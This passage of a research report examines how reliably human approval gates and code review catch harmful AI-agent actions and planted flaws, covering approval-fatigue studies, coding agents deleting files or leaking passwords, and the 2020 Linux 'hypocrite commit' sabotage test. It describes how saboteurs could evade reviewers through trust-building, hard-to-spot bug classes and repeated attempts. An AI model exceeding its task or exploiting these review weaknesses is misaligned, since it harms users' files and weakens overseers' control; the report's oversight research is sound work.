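A third group of 44 people used an AI model that automatically allowed eight actions and passed the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the user. This group approved 46% of the unrequested actions, even though they had fewer requests to review and a much larger share of those deserved a refusal. If fatigue or the rarity of bad requests explained most of the approvals, this group should have done better than the group that decided on all 18 actions. But a session of a few minutes is too short to say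 much about fatigue, and nobody's real money or messages were at risk.

### What the person can see

Yan's participants could read exactly what they were approving, but often the request alone doesn't contain the reason to refuse it. Suppose a user lets an agent send summary totals to an auditor but forbids it to send the underlying invoices. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a report. The user has approved this recipient, and the report has an ordinary file name but contains the invoices.

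Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much it helps to show people more information when they judge an AI agent's requests. They gave each of 80 unpaid volunteers one of four displays and 12 requests to judge, half of which broke the user's original instructions. The first display briefly described the next action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth presented the same facts as the log, but combined them into one statement of what the action would do, with links to the evidence.

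The last two columns of this table show the signal detection measures for the pooled results. A lower c means reviewers were more ready to object.

| Display | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time | d′ | c |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16 s | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23 s | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Instructions and full log | 32.5% | 12.5% | 39 s | 1.60 | 0.35 |
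| Statement of the consequence | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33 s | 1.77 | 0.19 |

When people had more information, the share of harmful requests they caught rose from 45% to 76%. They became somewhat better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, but part of the rise came from being more willing to object, and people with the fullest displays refused more legitimate work.

Giving people the facts affected approvals more than arranging the facts neatly. People approved harmful requests less often with the statement of the consequence than with the log, by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When the harm depended on several connected steps, people approved 7 of 30 requests with either display.

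Half of the requests in this experiment were harmful, a far higher share than reviewers would see at any approval gate in real use. The low-prevalence effect suggests that the same people would catch fewer harmful requests after a long run of harmless ones. Even under these favourable conditions, people given the short description approved more than half of the harmful requests. Many permission prompts also give a short description.

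### When agents damage files

Field reports suggest that people often can't see what they are approving, or have stopped looking. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents that mishandled files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe demonstrated attacks or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. It excludes cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

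They found that the user's review, or lack of review, contributed to 105 of the reports (36%). In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without approval, often through a setting called "YOLO mode". In 31, the agent requested approval, but the prompt gave the user too little information to make a real decision. A few reports involved both problems.

In the 80 reports of automatic approval, no person looked at the action, so these aren't misses in the usual sense. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to the number of prompts, which can reach hundreds per session and make switching them off seem the only practical way to work. In one report, a user turned off protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. An experiment in which participants must answer every prompt can't capture this failure, so its catch rates will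 be too high for any workplace where people can turn the prompts off.

The 31 reports of unhelpful prompts resemble the plainest display in Hossain's experiment. A prompt typically shows the command the agent wants to run, but not its effect on the user's files. One agent asked its user to approve a long string of code just to replace a single word in a file. A short command can be just as hard to judge if it starts a script whose contents the prompt doesn't show. More attention wouldn't help much in such cases unless the user opened and read the script.

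Among reports that say when the user found out, 83% of users noticed the harm immediately after it had happened. People may therefore do better if they review the results of an action rather than the command behind it. Zhong and colleagues applied this idea in YoloFS, a file system that keeps an agent's changes separate from the real files until the user has seen a list of them and decided whether to accept them. They tested it on 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects. In eight, the agent noticed the problem and undid it. In the other three, the changes looked consistent with the task, so it was left to the user to reject them. A saboteur would aim for this kind of change, and a list of altered files helps only if the user recognises that one of them is wrong. YoloFS also can't undo a leak, such as a password already sent to an attacker.

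The collection shows how review fails, but these numbers aren't failure rates. People publish a report when an agent wipes their disk, but rarely when they read a prompt, see a problem and click "no".

### What approval rates show

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked for permission before it changed a file or ran most commands. Anthropic reported that users approved roughly 93% of these prompts and paid less attention to each one as the number of prompts grew. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published by Anthropic in August 2026, gives a newer figure of 97%.

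Anthropic notes that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a perfectly attentive person would also approve. The 97% approval rate therefore doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. Harmful requests are so rare that the overall rate is almost no evidence of how people handle them.

Yan's results make this concrete. Suppose that people with the same approval rates as the group that decided on everything supervised an agent that went beyond its task in 1% of its requests. They would approve 94.1% of the other 99% and 40.3% of the 1%, and the log would show an approval rate of

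0.99 × 94.1% + 0.01 × 40.3% = 93.6%

This is very close to Anthropic's earlier figure, even though these people would be refusing most of the unrequested actions. The approval rate would be 93.2% if they refused every one and 94.2% if they approved every one, so perfect and useless review differ by only one percentage point. A change in the kind of commands that agents ask about could easily move the rate by more than that, so the rise from 93% to 97% isn't good evidence of growing fatigue either.

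Testing whether human approval stops harmful actions requires planting harmful requests and measuring how often people approve those alone. Anthropic appears to have done this when it compared human approval with auto mode, in which an AI model checks the agent's actions. According to a blog post about the results by the software vendor Hyrax, people stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while the model stopped 937 (89%).

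If this is right, people approved 86% of the dangerous commands, which is much stronger evidence against manual approval than the 97% overall approval rate. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, because it published the comparison to explain why it was making auto mode the default. The 13.6% of dangerous commands that people stopped is also well below the 45% of harmful requests that Hossain's volunteers caught with a short description, though half of the requests in that experiment were harmful. People still did better than chance, since refusing 3% of requests at random would have stopped only about 3% of the dangerous ones.

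Hyrax reports that people stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. This decline is the most direct evidence of approval fatigue so far. The model's rate stayed level, which makes it less likely that the later commands were harder to recognise. Habituation to repeated warnings would produce such a decline.

People may have become more reluctant to object rather than stopped reading. If they had refused 5% of harmless requests at the start and 1% later, the signal detection formulas would predict a fall in refusals of harmful requests from 17% to about 5%, with no loss of ability. The result is the same for whoever owns the files, but the two problems need different remedies. A rest might help someone who has stopped reading, while someone who has lowered their suspicion for good reason may need to see some harmful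 requests before raising it again.

Hyrax also reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes before starting a task, and concludes that developers read plans carefully but click through prompts by reflex. That may be right, but users have far more ordinary reasons to reject a plan than a prompt, since even a safe plan may not be what they had in mind. Rejection and approval rates alone therefore don't prove how carefully developers read.

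### Asking less often

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue as a result of clicking "approve" too often. One way to ask users less often is to run the agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can work freely and needs permission only to act outside it. Anthropic says this reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use.

Fewer prompts should also make people readier to object if the sandbox mainly removes harmless requests, because a larger share of the remaining requests will be harmful. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, five of them harmful. If the sandbox makes 840 of the harmless requests unnecessary, the user sees 160 requests, and the harmful share rises from 0.5% to about 3%. Sawyer and Hancock's email filter had the opposite effect, because it removed attacks and made the remaining ones rarer.

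The example assumes that all five harmful requests still reach the user. An agent can also do damage inside the sandbox, where it doesn't have to ask for approval. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, agents deleted project files that the sandbox allowed them to change and leaked passwords that users had shared with the sandbox. Sandboxes also blocked legitimate work, and agents then asked to run the blocked command again without the sandbox. Users who saw that request repeatedly tended to turn the sandbox off.

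The 84% figure measures only how much less often people had to decide, so it doesn't show whether they decided well afterwards. Yan's participants who saw fewer requests approved about as many unrequested actions as those who saw all 18, so reducing the number of requests doesn't guarantee better decisions. Another test with planted requests is needed to show whether people with a sandbox catch more of the harmful ones that still reach them.

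## Records of everyday code review

Many software projects keep every review online, with the diff, the reviewers' comments and the final decision. These archives cover hundreds of thousands of reviews by people doing their normal work rather than taking part in an experiment. As far as anyone knows, nearly all the flaws in them are honest mistakes, so the archives are better evidence about ordinary review than about detecting sabotage.

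### Caught and missed in Chromium OS

In *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?*, Paul, Turzo and Bosu (2021) studied Chromium OS, an open-source operating system that requires every change to be reviewed. They searched 404,878 reviews from 2011 to 2019 for 105 words such as "overflow" and "exploit", then read the matching comments. In 516 reviews, a reviewer had pointed out a real security defect and the code's author had agreed.

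To find flaws that reviewers had missed, the researchers traced 239 security bugs that the project had already fixed back to the changes that had introduced them. They found 374 such changes that reviewers had approved.

The study has a case-control design, which medical researchers use to compare people who have a disease with people who don't. Researchers collect the two groups separately, so the sizes of the groups don't show how common each outcome is. The study's 890 flawed changes include 516 that reviewers caught, but this doesn't mean that reviewers catch 58% of flawed changes. Counting the misses as 239 bugs instead of 374 changes would raise the figure to 68%.

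### Flaws that nobody has found

A more serious problem, which planted flaws avoid, is that project records leave out the escaped flaws nobody has found yet. Suppose reviewers caught C flaws, people have since found E of those that escaped, and f is the share of all escaped flaws that people have found so far. Then:

computed catch rate = C ÷ (C + E)

true catch rate = C ÷ (C + E ÷ f)

The rate computed from the Chromium OS numbers is 58%. If people have found half of the escaped flaws, the true rate is 41%, and if they have found a tenth, it is 12%. Nobody knows what fraction has been found, so we can't tell from the records which of these rates is closer to the truth.

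The number of known flaws also depends on how hard people look. In 2014, researchers discovered Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that had been in released versions for two years. A count of OpenSSL's review failures made in 2013 would have missed the change that introduced it. The discovery drew much more attention to the library, which *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021) gives as a possible reason people found more vulnerabilities in it.

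For planted flaws, f is probably smaller. Users report honest mistakes when a program crashes or gives wrong results, and a careful saboteur would avoid both. The same problem affects the catch rates researchers computed for memory bugs in the Linux kernel.

Some catches are also missing from the records, for example when a reviewer warns the author in person or uses none of the 105 search words. This makes the computed rate too low. Researchers can reduce that error by reading more comments, but the comments won't reveal flaws that everyone overlooked.

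### The kinds that escaped

Paul and colleagues sorted the 890 changes by type of weakness. The table shows most of the types and combines two closely related ones in the third row.

| Weakness | Caught | Escaped | Share escaped |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Use of a function known to be dangerous | 53 | 0 | 0% |
| Failure to release memory or another resource | 71 | 4 | 5% |
| Poor coordination of tasks that run at the same time | 182 | 23 | 11% |
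| Wrong calculation, such as the size of a memory area | 65 | 17 | 21% |
| Data or resources exposed to the wrong users or programs | 15 | 35 | 70% |
| Faulty access control | 8 | 58 | 88% |
| Improper input validation | 9 | 72 | 89% |
| Use of a resource after its release | 3 | 62 | 95% |
| Failure to verify that data is authentic | 0 | 13 | 100% |

The percentages differ greatly between rows, although they are not miss rates, for the reasons already given. Paul and colleagues attribute these differences to how much code a reviewer has to understand. A reviewer can see a dangerous function in a single line, but to notice that a program uses memory it has already released, they may have to follow that memory through several files, most of which the diff doesn't show.

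The search method probably exaggerates the differences in how often reviewers caught each kind of flaw. The search words included "race", "deadlock" and the names of several dangerous functions, which made catches of those kinds easier to find. But they also included "permission", "privilege" and "injection", and the search still found few catches involving access control or input validation.

The two groups may also differ in severity. Every escaped flaw was serious enough for the project to record it as a security bug, but a reviewer's remark about two tasks that might interfere with each other could count as a catch even if nobody would have exploited the problem.

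In Braz and colleagues' experiment, most reviewers also missed the less familiar form of improper input validation in the holiday program. The experiment and the archive both suggest that this weakness is hard to spot.

### The circumstances of a miss

The researchers also compared 18 features of the reviews, such as the size of the change and the reviewer's history. They dropped six that largely duplicated others, and nine of the remaining 12 differed significantly between catches and misses.

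The best predictor of a missed flaw was the number of directories (folders) a change touched, with misses more likely when it touched more of them. When the author labelled the change as a bug fix, the odds of a catch were 4.55 times as high. The label may make reviewers more alert, like the security request in Braz and colleagues' experiment. Reviewers were also more likely to catch a flaw if they had handled a larger share of the file's earlier reviews, or if they and the author had often reviewed each other's code.

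Reviewers who had done more reviews in total were more likely to miss a flaw. Paul and colleagues suggest that frequent reviewers may grow tired, hurry, or lack the specific skills that security requires. Alternatively, projects may send their hardest changes to their busiest reviewers. Either way, the archive, like the experiments, gives little support for relying on the most senior person.

The number of reviewers made no significant difference. This suggests that adding a second approver may not help, although projects may assign extra reviewers to risky changes, which would hide a benefit.

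Reviewers caught more flaws in longer reviews, but "review time" here means the hours or days from the start of a review to the final decision. A reviewer who finds a flaw usually sends the change back, and the correction takes time. Catching a flaw may therefore have lengthened the review, so this result is weak evidence about whether slower reading helps.

### What reviewers look for

Reviewers spend much of their effort on problems other than bugs in a program's behavior. Mäntylä and Lassenius (2009) classified the defects found in nine industrial and 23 student reviews. About three-quarters did not affect what the program visibly did, and mainly made the code harder to understand or change. Bacchelli and Bird similarly found that few review comments at Microsoft concerned defects. One senior developer told them of reviews in which "someone commented on formatting while missing the fact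 that there were security issues".

*Security Defect Detection via Code Review* (2023) describes a search for security terms in code review comments from four projects in the OpenStack (cloud software) and Qt (a toolkit for building applications) communities. Of the 20,995 comments that matched, only 614 (3%) were about security.

Charoenwet and colleagues (2024), in *Toward effective secure code reviews*, examined 135,560 code review comments from OpenSSL and PHP. Reviewers had raised concerns in 35 of 40 categories of coding weakness, but they discussed memory errors and resource management less than the projects' past vulnerabilities would suggest. The developers who wrote the code tried to fix the problem in only about 40% of cases. In many others, they only acknowledged it, or they disagreed with the reviewers about the solution and the weakness remained.

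Developers' accounts help explain why security comes up so seldom. For *Software Security during Modern Code Review*, Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed ten developers and surveyed 182 without at first disclosing their interest in security. When asked what they focused on in a review, nine of the 182 (5%) mentioned security and 23 mentioned performance. Once vulnerabilities came up in the survey, 111 (61%) said they always considered security.

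The second answer probably overstates how much reviewers attend to security, because few people like to admit that they ignore it. The first may understate it, since someone can check for security flaws without listing them in a short reply. But the plain reviewers in the 2022 experiment behaved much more as the first answer suggests.

Seven of the ten interviewees assumed that another team or another part of the system took care of security. A front-end developer, who works on what users see, thought security was more a matter for the back end, where the data is. A back-end developer said they could not easily check for vulnerabilities on the front end. A flaw in how the two parts fit together could get past both developers. Only 12% of survey respondents had security experts review their changes.

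The survey respondents most often named a lack of knowledge or training as the obstacle (44 people), and only six named a lack of time. More time would therefore help some reviewers, but not those who can't recognise the flaw.

### Size, speed and the order of files

Bosu, Carver and colleagues analysed 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes (*Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes*, 2014). That is about one in 650, compared with one in 785 for the catches in Chromium OS. At those rates, someone who reviews ten changes a week would see a recorded security catch about once every 15 to 18 months. The true share of vulnerable changes must be higher, but reviewers get feedback only on the ones that somebody notices. The low-prevalence effect should be strong under these conditions.

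Changes with more modified lines were more likely to be vulnerable. More code leaves more room for mistakes, so this doesn't necessarily mean that reviewers read large changes badly. Together with the Chromium OS result on directories, though, the finding is a good argument for small changes, which contain fewer flaws and make each flaw easier to find.

Experienced contributors wrote most of the vulnerable changes, but a change by a less experienced contributor was between 1.8 and 24 times as likely to be vulnerable as one by an experienced contributor. Part of this gap may arise because reviewers read newcomers' code more suspiciously and so find more flaws in it. Extra suspicion of newcomers makes sense for catching honest mistakes, but it offers little protection against a saboteur who first builds up a good record.

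Many teams limit reviewers to about 400 lines of code in one sitting and about 500 lines an hour. These limits come largely from a study at the network equipment company Cisco, which SmartBear published in its book *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). The study covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code. Reviewers reported fewer defects per thousand lines when they read faster or had more code to review.

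Defects found per thousand lines can't be converted into a catch rate because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. A large change may include long stretches of simple or copied code with few defects, and a reviewer who finds several problems slows down to write about them. Either would produce the same pattern even if reviewers stayed equally attentive. Cisco's developers also chose their own pace, and SmartBear sold the review tool they were using. People plausibly miss more when they rush, but the study is weak evidence for a limit at any particular number of lines.

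The order in which a reviewer sees the files also matters, according to both review records and an experiment. Popular review tools list files alphabetically. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) examined 219,476 pull requests (proposed changes submitted through GitHub, a website for sharing code) from 138 Java projects. Files near the top received more comments than those further down, even after the researchers accounted for differences such as the number of added lines.

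They then gave 106 people a code change with two unrelated defects in separate files, and switched the order of the files for half of them. The order made no difference for one defect, but the odds of finding the other were 64% lower when its file came last. If 60% of reviewers would catch that defect with its file first, about 35% would catch it with the file last.

Two defects, only one of which showed the effect, are too few to establish how common it is. A tool could easily guard against the effect by showing each reviewer the files in a different order.

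### Twice as many changes to review

AI has increased the amount of code that people have to review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a medium-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer called for the number of merged (accepted) pull requests per engineer to double within a year. The number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90% of them as written by AI.

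The number of pull requests at the company roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests to review, and the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

| Share of pull requests | Earlier | By April 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|
| With at least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
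| With an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

These percentages understate the increase in pull requests without a human reviewer, because the total number of pull requests also grew. For every 100 pull requests the company had in the earlier period, 11 had no human reviewer. It later had about 310 for every earlier 100, and 32% of those, or about 99, had no human reviewer. That is about a ninefold increase.

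The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without a comment roughly doubled. It seems unlikely that reviewers found time to read the extra code just as carefully, and the steady number of commented reviews looks like a limit on how much they could read closely. An approval without a comment may still follow a careful reading, especially of a small change.

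People seemed to review AI-written code no less carefully than other code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labelled as AI-written were about as likely as the others to get a human review and received about 9% more comments. The decline in human review apparently affected all code.

Despite these changes, the share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo an earlier pull request, fell slightly. Authors were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but acknowledge that such measures miss many defects. The measures are almost useless for judging sabotage, because teams revert a change when they notice a problem, and a backdoor can work as its author intended without anyone noticing.

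They also call the merge rate essentially flat, although the share of unmerged pull requests rose from 9% to 15%. Reviewers may have rejected more, or developers may have abandoned more drafts that took little effort to produce. The overall rate doesn't show which happened.

This was a single company that was enthusiastic about AI and did not limit spending on AI coding tools. Review may not fall behind as much at firms that adopt the tools more slowly.

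### Who reviews an agent's code

In July 2026, LeadDev's *AI-coding agents kill team collaboration* reported that the same developer both reviewed and modified the AI's work in 79% of agent-written pull requests, with "no second set of eyes". The figure comes from Raida and Hou's *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects* (2026), which analysed 25,264 pull requests that three coding agents produced between May and July 2025. One person did both jobs in 19,488 of them, or 77%, so the published figure of 78.9% presumably excludes some pull requests from the total.

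A developer who corrects an agent's code and then approves the result is partly checking their own work. In a small project, there may be nobody else to review it. Projects with up to five contributors averaged 50 agent-written pull requests each, compared with six or seven in larger projects, so they have a large effect on the overall figures. But having the same person correct and approve the code was also the most common pattern in large projects, where a second reviewer should be easier to find.

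The 79% probably overstates how often people changed the code themselves. Raida and Hou treated a contribution as human unless its author's name or description contained a word such as "codex" or "bot", so they could have counted contributions from an agent working under its user's name as human.

Two other studies found much less human editing. Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, found that 45% of merged agent-written pull requests had changed between submission and merging. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged pull requests and saw reviewers request or make revisions in only 15%, and no sign of either in another 79%.

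The appearance of 79% in both studies is a coincidence, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. If a person had modified four-fifths of these pull requests, far more than 15% should have shown visible human involvement. Both samples came from the same public collection of agent-written pull requests, so their projects overlap. Peralta's team kept only the more popular projects and included two additional agents, but the way each team identified human work probably explains more of the gap. The manual reading by Peralta's team seems the better guide to what reviewers visibly did, although it can't show whether someone read the code and found nothing to change.

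Watanabe and colleagues found that most pull requests needed no revision, whether they were written by humans (59%) or agents (55%).

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) compared agent-written and human-written pull requests in the same projects. Of the agent-written ones, 71% had some kind of review, and a person took part in 42% of those reviews. People therefore took part in reviewing about 30% of agent-written pull requests (71% × 42%), almost the same as the 31% for human-written ones.

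Of the human comments on agent-written code, 26% gave instructions to an AI agent, compared with 2% of comments on human-written code. A count of comments may therefore overstate how closely people examined the agent's code.

*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison by Khelifi and colleagues that found a wider difference, with people intervening in a smaller share of agent-written pull requests than of human-written ones. In both groups, the typical pull request had no comments on specific lines of code.

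## The Linux kernel test of 2020

In August 2020, Qiushi Wu, a doctoral student at the University of Minnesota, and Kangjie Lu, an assistant professor there, sent deliberately faulty patches to the Linux kernel to see how maintainers would respond to sabotage. Archives of everyday review can't show this because they contain hardly any known sabotage. Unlike the participants in most experiments with planted flaws, the maintainers were doing their normal work and did not know they were being tested.

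In *On the Feasibility of Stealthily Introducing Vulnerabilities in Open-Source Software*, Wu and Lu use the term "hypocrite commit" for a small patch that appears to fix a minor problem but creates a more serious one. Their own patches changed only a few lines each and were intended to make the kernel mishandle memory or other resources it had already released, an error that attackers can sometimes exploit. They sent the patches from Gmail accounts under two false names, James Bond and George Acosta.

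### The ban and the withdrawn paper

The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, accepted the paper in November 2020. Lu shared the abstract on Twitter, where people objected strongly to the ethics of the test. In December, Wu and Lu (2020) apologised in *Clarifications on the “hypocrite commit” work (FAQ)* for taking up maintainers' time but defended the experiment as safe.

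The dispute resumed in April 2021, when Lu's group submitted five more patches to the kernel, all of poor quality. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, took them for a new experiment. "Please stop submitting known-invalid patches," he wrote, according to It's FOSS's *Here's Why University of Minnesota is Getting Banned From Contributing to Linux*. On 20 April he asked the community to stop accepting patches from the university, and he began re-reviewing those that maintainers had already accepted.

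His suspicion seems to have been wrong. Lu (2021) told the kernel mailing list that the group had sent the April patches in good faith for a separate project, though they were superfluous. The kernel developer Pavel Machek (2021) also concluded that there had been deception in 2020 but none in 2021, and asked whether the kernel developers owed the university an apology. A ban on university addresses would not have stopped the original test, because Wu and Lu had used Gmail.

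Wu and Lu (2021) withdrew the paper on 26 April. In their letter to the conference, they said they did not want to benefit from having studied the kernel community without its consent, and did not want other researchers to copy their method. Neither reason concerns the accuracy of the results. Derek Jones, who writes the blog The Shape of Code, complained that the paper doesn't report how its three submissions turned out, even though three submissions are not hard to measure.

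### Five patches, three of them faulty

Some press reports got the number of faulty patches wrong. For example, Neowin's *Here is Linux Advisory Board's ruling on University of Minnesota's "hypocrite commits"* describes all five patches sent under the false names as invalid. The emails show that not all of them were. The researchers published these emails on 27 April in the University of Minnesota's *A Full Disclosure of the Case Study of the “Hypocrite Commits” Paper* (2021). The Technical Advisory Board of the Linux Foundation, a group of kernel developers, then gave its own verdict on each patch in *Report on University of Minnesota Breach-of-Trust Incident* (Mason, Rostedt and colleagues, 2021).

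The table names each patch after the part of the kernel it would have changed.

| Patch and date sent | What it was | First reply after | Maintainers' response | Did they identify the flaw? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware, 4 August | Ordinary fix | No reply | Ignored it | No planted flaw |
| Console, 9 August | Faulty | 7 hours | Refused it as a repeat of an earlier mistake | Yes |
| Encryption driver, 20 August | Meant to be faulty, but valid | 7 days | Accepted it | No flaw to identify |
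| RapidIO (links between chips), 20 August | Faulty | 5 hours | Objected to other problems | No |
| Flash memory, 21 August | Faulty | 6 days | Suggested moving the new lines | No |

None of the three faulty patches entered the kernel, and no maintainer approved one of them at any stage.

The firmware patch was not part of the test. The researchers say they had set up their email program with the false name "James Bond" and forgot to change it back. Mason and colleagues find this believable, because the group had earlier sent a similar fix under a real name. The maintainer ignored the patch because, by the time he looked at it, kernel developers knew the name was false.

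The encryption patch added one error message. Wu and Lu thought the patch would introduce a memory bug, but they had misunderstood how part of the kernel works, and the maintainer was right to accept it. Eric Biggers (2021), another kernel developer, worked this out from the public emails before the researchers disclosed it. The paper had presented the patch as one of its three examples of a hypocrite commit. In signal detection terms, accepting it was a correct approval, so it is not evidence of how often maintainers miss flaws.

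### How the three faulty patches failed

A maintainer refused the console patch because it reminded him of a nearly identical one that maintainers had accepted and then removed in 2019. He didn't describe the memory bug in his email, but he cited the earlier removal, which is enough to count as a catch. Mason and colleagues call the patch a copy, while the researchers say they hadn't known about the earlier one. Either way, reviewers missed this flaw the first time and caught it the second because somebody remembered the earlier mistake. Kroah-Hartman had even given a talk about the earlier patch.

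The reviewer of the RapidIO patch found a different memory bug in the same part of the code, along with some untidy error handling, and explained how to rewrite it. He didn't mention the planted flaw, but his suggested rewrite would have reordered the steps, which would apparently have removed that flaw too. The sender never replied to the review.

The maintainer reviewing the flash-memory patch asked whether the new lines might fit better in a single place near the end of the function. Moving them there would have left the flaw in the code. A day later, the sender wrote that he had checked again and that the patch was "meaningless" because the kernel already did what it was adding.

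This patch also came from "James Bond". Eleven days earlier, in the discussion of the console patch, Kroah-Hartman had remarked "Nice name...". The flash-memory maintainer replied politely, as he might have to any newcomer. He worked on a different part of the kernel and apparently had not heard of Kroah-Hartman's suspicion.

### Did review work?

According to Mason and colleagues, maintainers caught or ignored every invalid patch, and "our patch-review processes worked as intended". The outcome supports this, but "caught" is generous for two of the three, the RapidIO and flash-memory patches. The emails about those two are closer to the researchers' own account, in which the reviewers objected to the patch but not to the planted flaw.

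Wu and Lu drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They claimed to have shown that the attack was practical. They also wrote that they had stopped the faulty patches themselves by pointing out the bug as soon as a maintainer approved a patch, and that in all three cases the maintainers confirmed they would not go ahead. The published emails contain no such exchange, because no maintainer approved a faulty patch.

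The one approval shows a weakness in the safety plan. Wu and Lu were counting on a delay between a maintainer's approval and the patch entering the code, but the maintainer of the encryption driver replied that he had already applied the patch. If it had been as faulty as Wu and Lu intended, the flaw would have been in his copy of the code before they could warn him. Wu and Lu also wrote in their paper that none of their bug-introducing patches became a commit (a change recorded in the project's code), although this one did.

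The catch rate is therefore one in three if a reviewer has to identify the planted flaw, and three in three if any objection that stops the patch counts. The second figure suits Linux fairly well, since a patch isn't merged until its author has answered the objections. But the researchers stopped after the first round of review, and a saboteur could have made the requested changes and tried again. Those changes would probably have removed the flaw in the RapidIO case, but the flaw in the flash-memory case would have survived unless a second reading exposed it.

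The more generous figure would be a poor guide to offices where a reviewer can correct a draft and send it immediately, because objecting to one sentence there doesn't stop the rest from being sent.

### What three patches can prove

Suppose each faulty patch has the same chance p of getting through, independently of the others. The chance that none of three gets through is (1 − p)³. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with the result, set this equal to 5%:

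(1 − p)³ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.37 = 0.63

The true pass rate could therefore be as high as about 63% (a one-sided 95% bound). Maintainers who let through 63% of such patches would still stop all three about one time in 20. If only the console patch counts as a catch, the conventional 95% interval for the catch rate runs from about 6% to 79%. Three patches are far too few to support either the board's confidence in review or the researchers' claim of a practical attack.

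The patches weren't a random sample of possible sabotage either. Wu and Lu looked through about 200 places in the code and chose ones they considered complicated, which should have made the flaws harder to catch than typical mistakes. But they wrote to the maintainers as strangers with no record of useful work, and one of them used the name James Bond. A saboteur who had first earned the maintainers' trust might have received a much easier review.

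That same month, Wu wrote to Kroah-Hartman under his real name, and Kroah-Hartman explained how that trust works. Maintainers expect trusted colleagues to stay around and fix their mistakes, he said, but not always to be right. When such a colleague passes on a collection of changes, maintainers don't review it again, because they trust that the colleague already has. This is probably unavoidable in a project that he said has about 4,000 contributors a year, but it means some changes get less scrutiny than these patches did.

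Wu and Lu also point out that an attacker whose patch fails can try another. Even if maintainers caught 80% of faulty patches, someone who made five independent attempts would have a 67% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.8⁵). Real attempts are not independent, though, because a series of bad patches from one person can arouse suspicion, as the reaction to "James Bond" shows. That reaction also shows that the suspicion may not reach everyone.

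### Catch rates from past memory bugs

The paper's other evidence comes from bugs introduced by accident. Wu and Lu collected use-after-free bugs, in which a program uses memory after releasing it, dating from between January 2015 and August 2020. Some had been merged into the kernel, and maintainers had caught others during review. The catch rate is the number caught divided by the total number caught or merged, as in the Chromium OS calculation.

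The baseline rate was 56.6%. It fell to 19.4% for bugs involving concurrency, where parts of a program run at the same time and can interfere with each other. It was between 36% and 42% for three other features that make code hard to follow. These studies of review are much larger than the test with the three patches, but the paper gives only percentages for most categories, so readers can't calculate a margin of error.

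Wu and Lu call the rates upper bounds because they could count only merged bugs that someone had found. The Chromium OS records have the same problem.

That reasoning assumes the researchers found every bug that maintainers caught. Reviewers sometimes stop a faulty patch without mentioning its worst flaw, as they did with the RapidIO and flash-memory patches. A search for discussions of memory bugs could easily miss such cases, and counting them as catches would raise the catch rate. Calling the reported rate an "upper bound" is therefore too strong, although the hidden bugs may well have the larger effect.

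When the researchers compared how long different bugs had survived in the kernel, they excluded from the baseline any bugs found by fuzzing, which is automated testing with huge numbers of unusual inputs. If they also excluded these bugs when calculating the baseline catch rate, they left out some that reviewers had missed, and 56.6% is too high for that reason as well. The rate for concurrency bugs may be even more inflated, since bugs that are hard to notice in review are often hard to find later.

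The Chromium OS records show nearly the opposite pattern. Reviewers there had caught most of the known cases of poorly coordinated concurrent tasks but very few of the known uses of a resource after its release. The categories differ, because the Linux figure for concurrency covers only bugs that led to a use-after-free. Still, the results differ too much to establish a catch rate for either kind of bug in general.

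The lower Linux figures are probably more relevant to sabotage than the baseline, because an attacker can choose which kind of bug to plant. The 19.4% is still a rate for honest mistakes, which nobody was trying to get past a reviewer.

### The re-review of 435 commits

After the ban, many kernel developers, now forewarned, went back over 435 commits connected with the university, nearly all of them sent in good faith. In a comment under LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair* (2021), the software security specialist David Wheeler noted that the board thanked 85 people in its report.

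| Verdict | Commits |
|---|---:|
| Correct | 349 |
| Incorrect and in need of fixing | 39 |
| Incorrect, but other developers had already fixed or removed it | 25 |
| No longer relevant, because the kernel had dropped the code | 12 |
| Older than the research group | 9 |
| Incorrect and removed at the author's request | 1 |
| Total | 435 |

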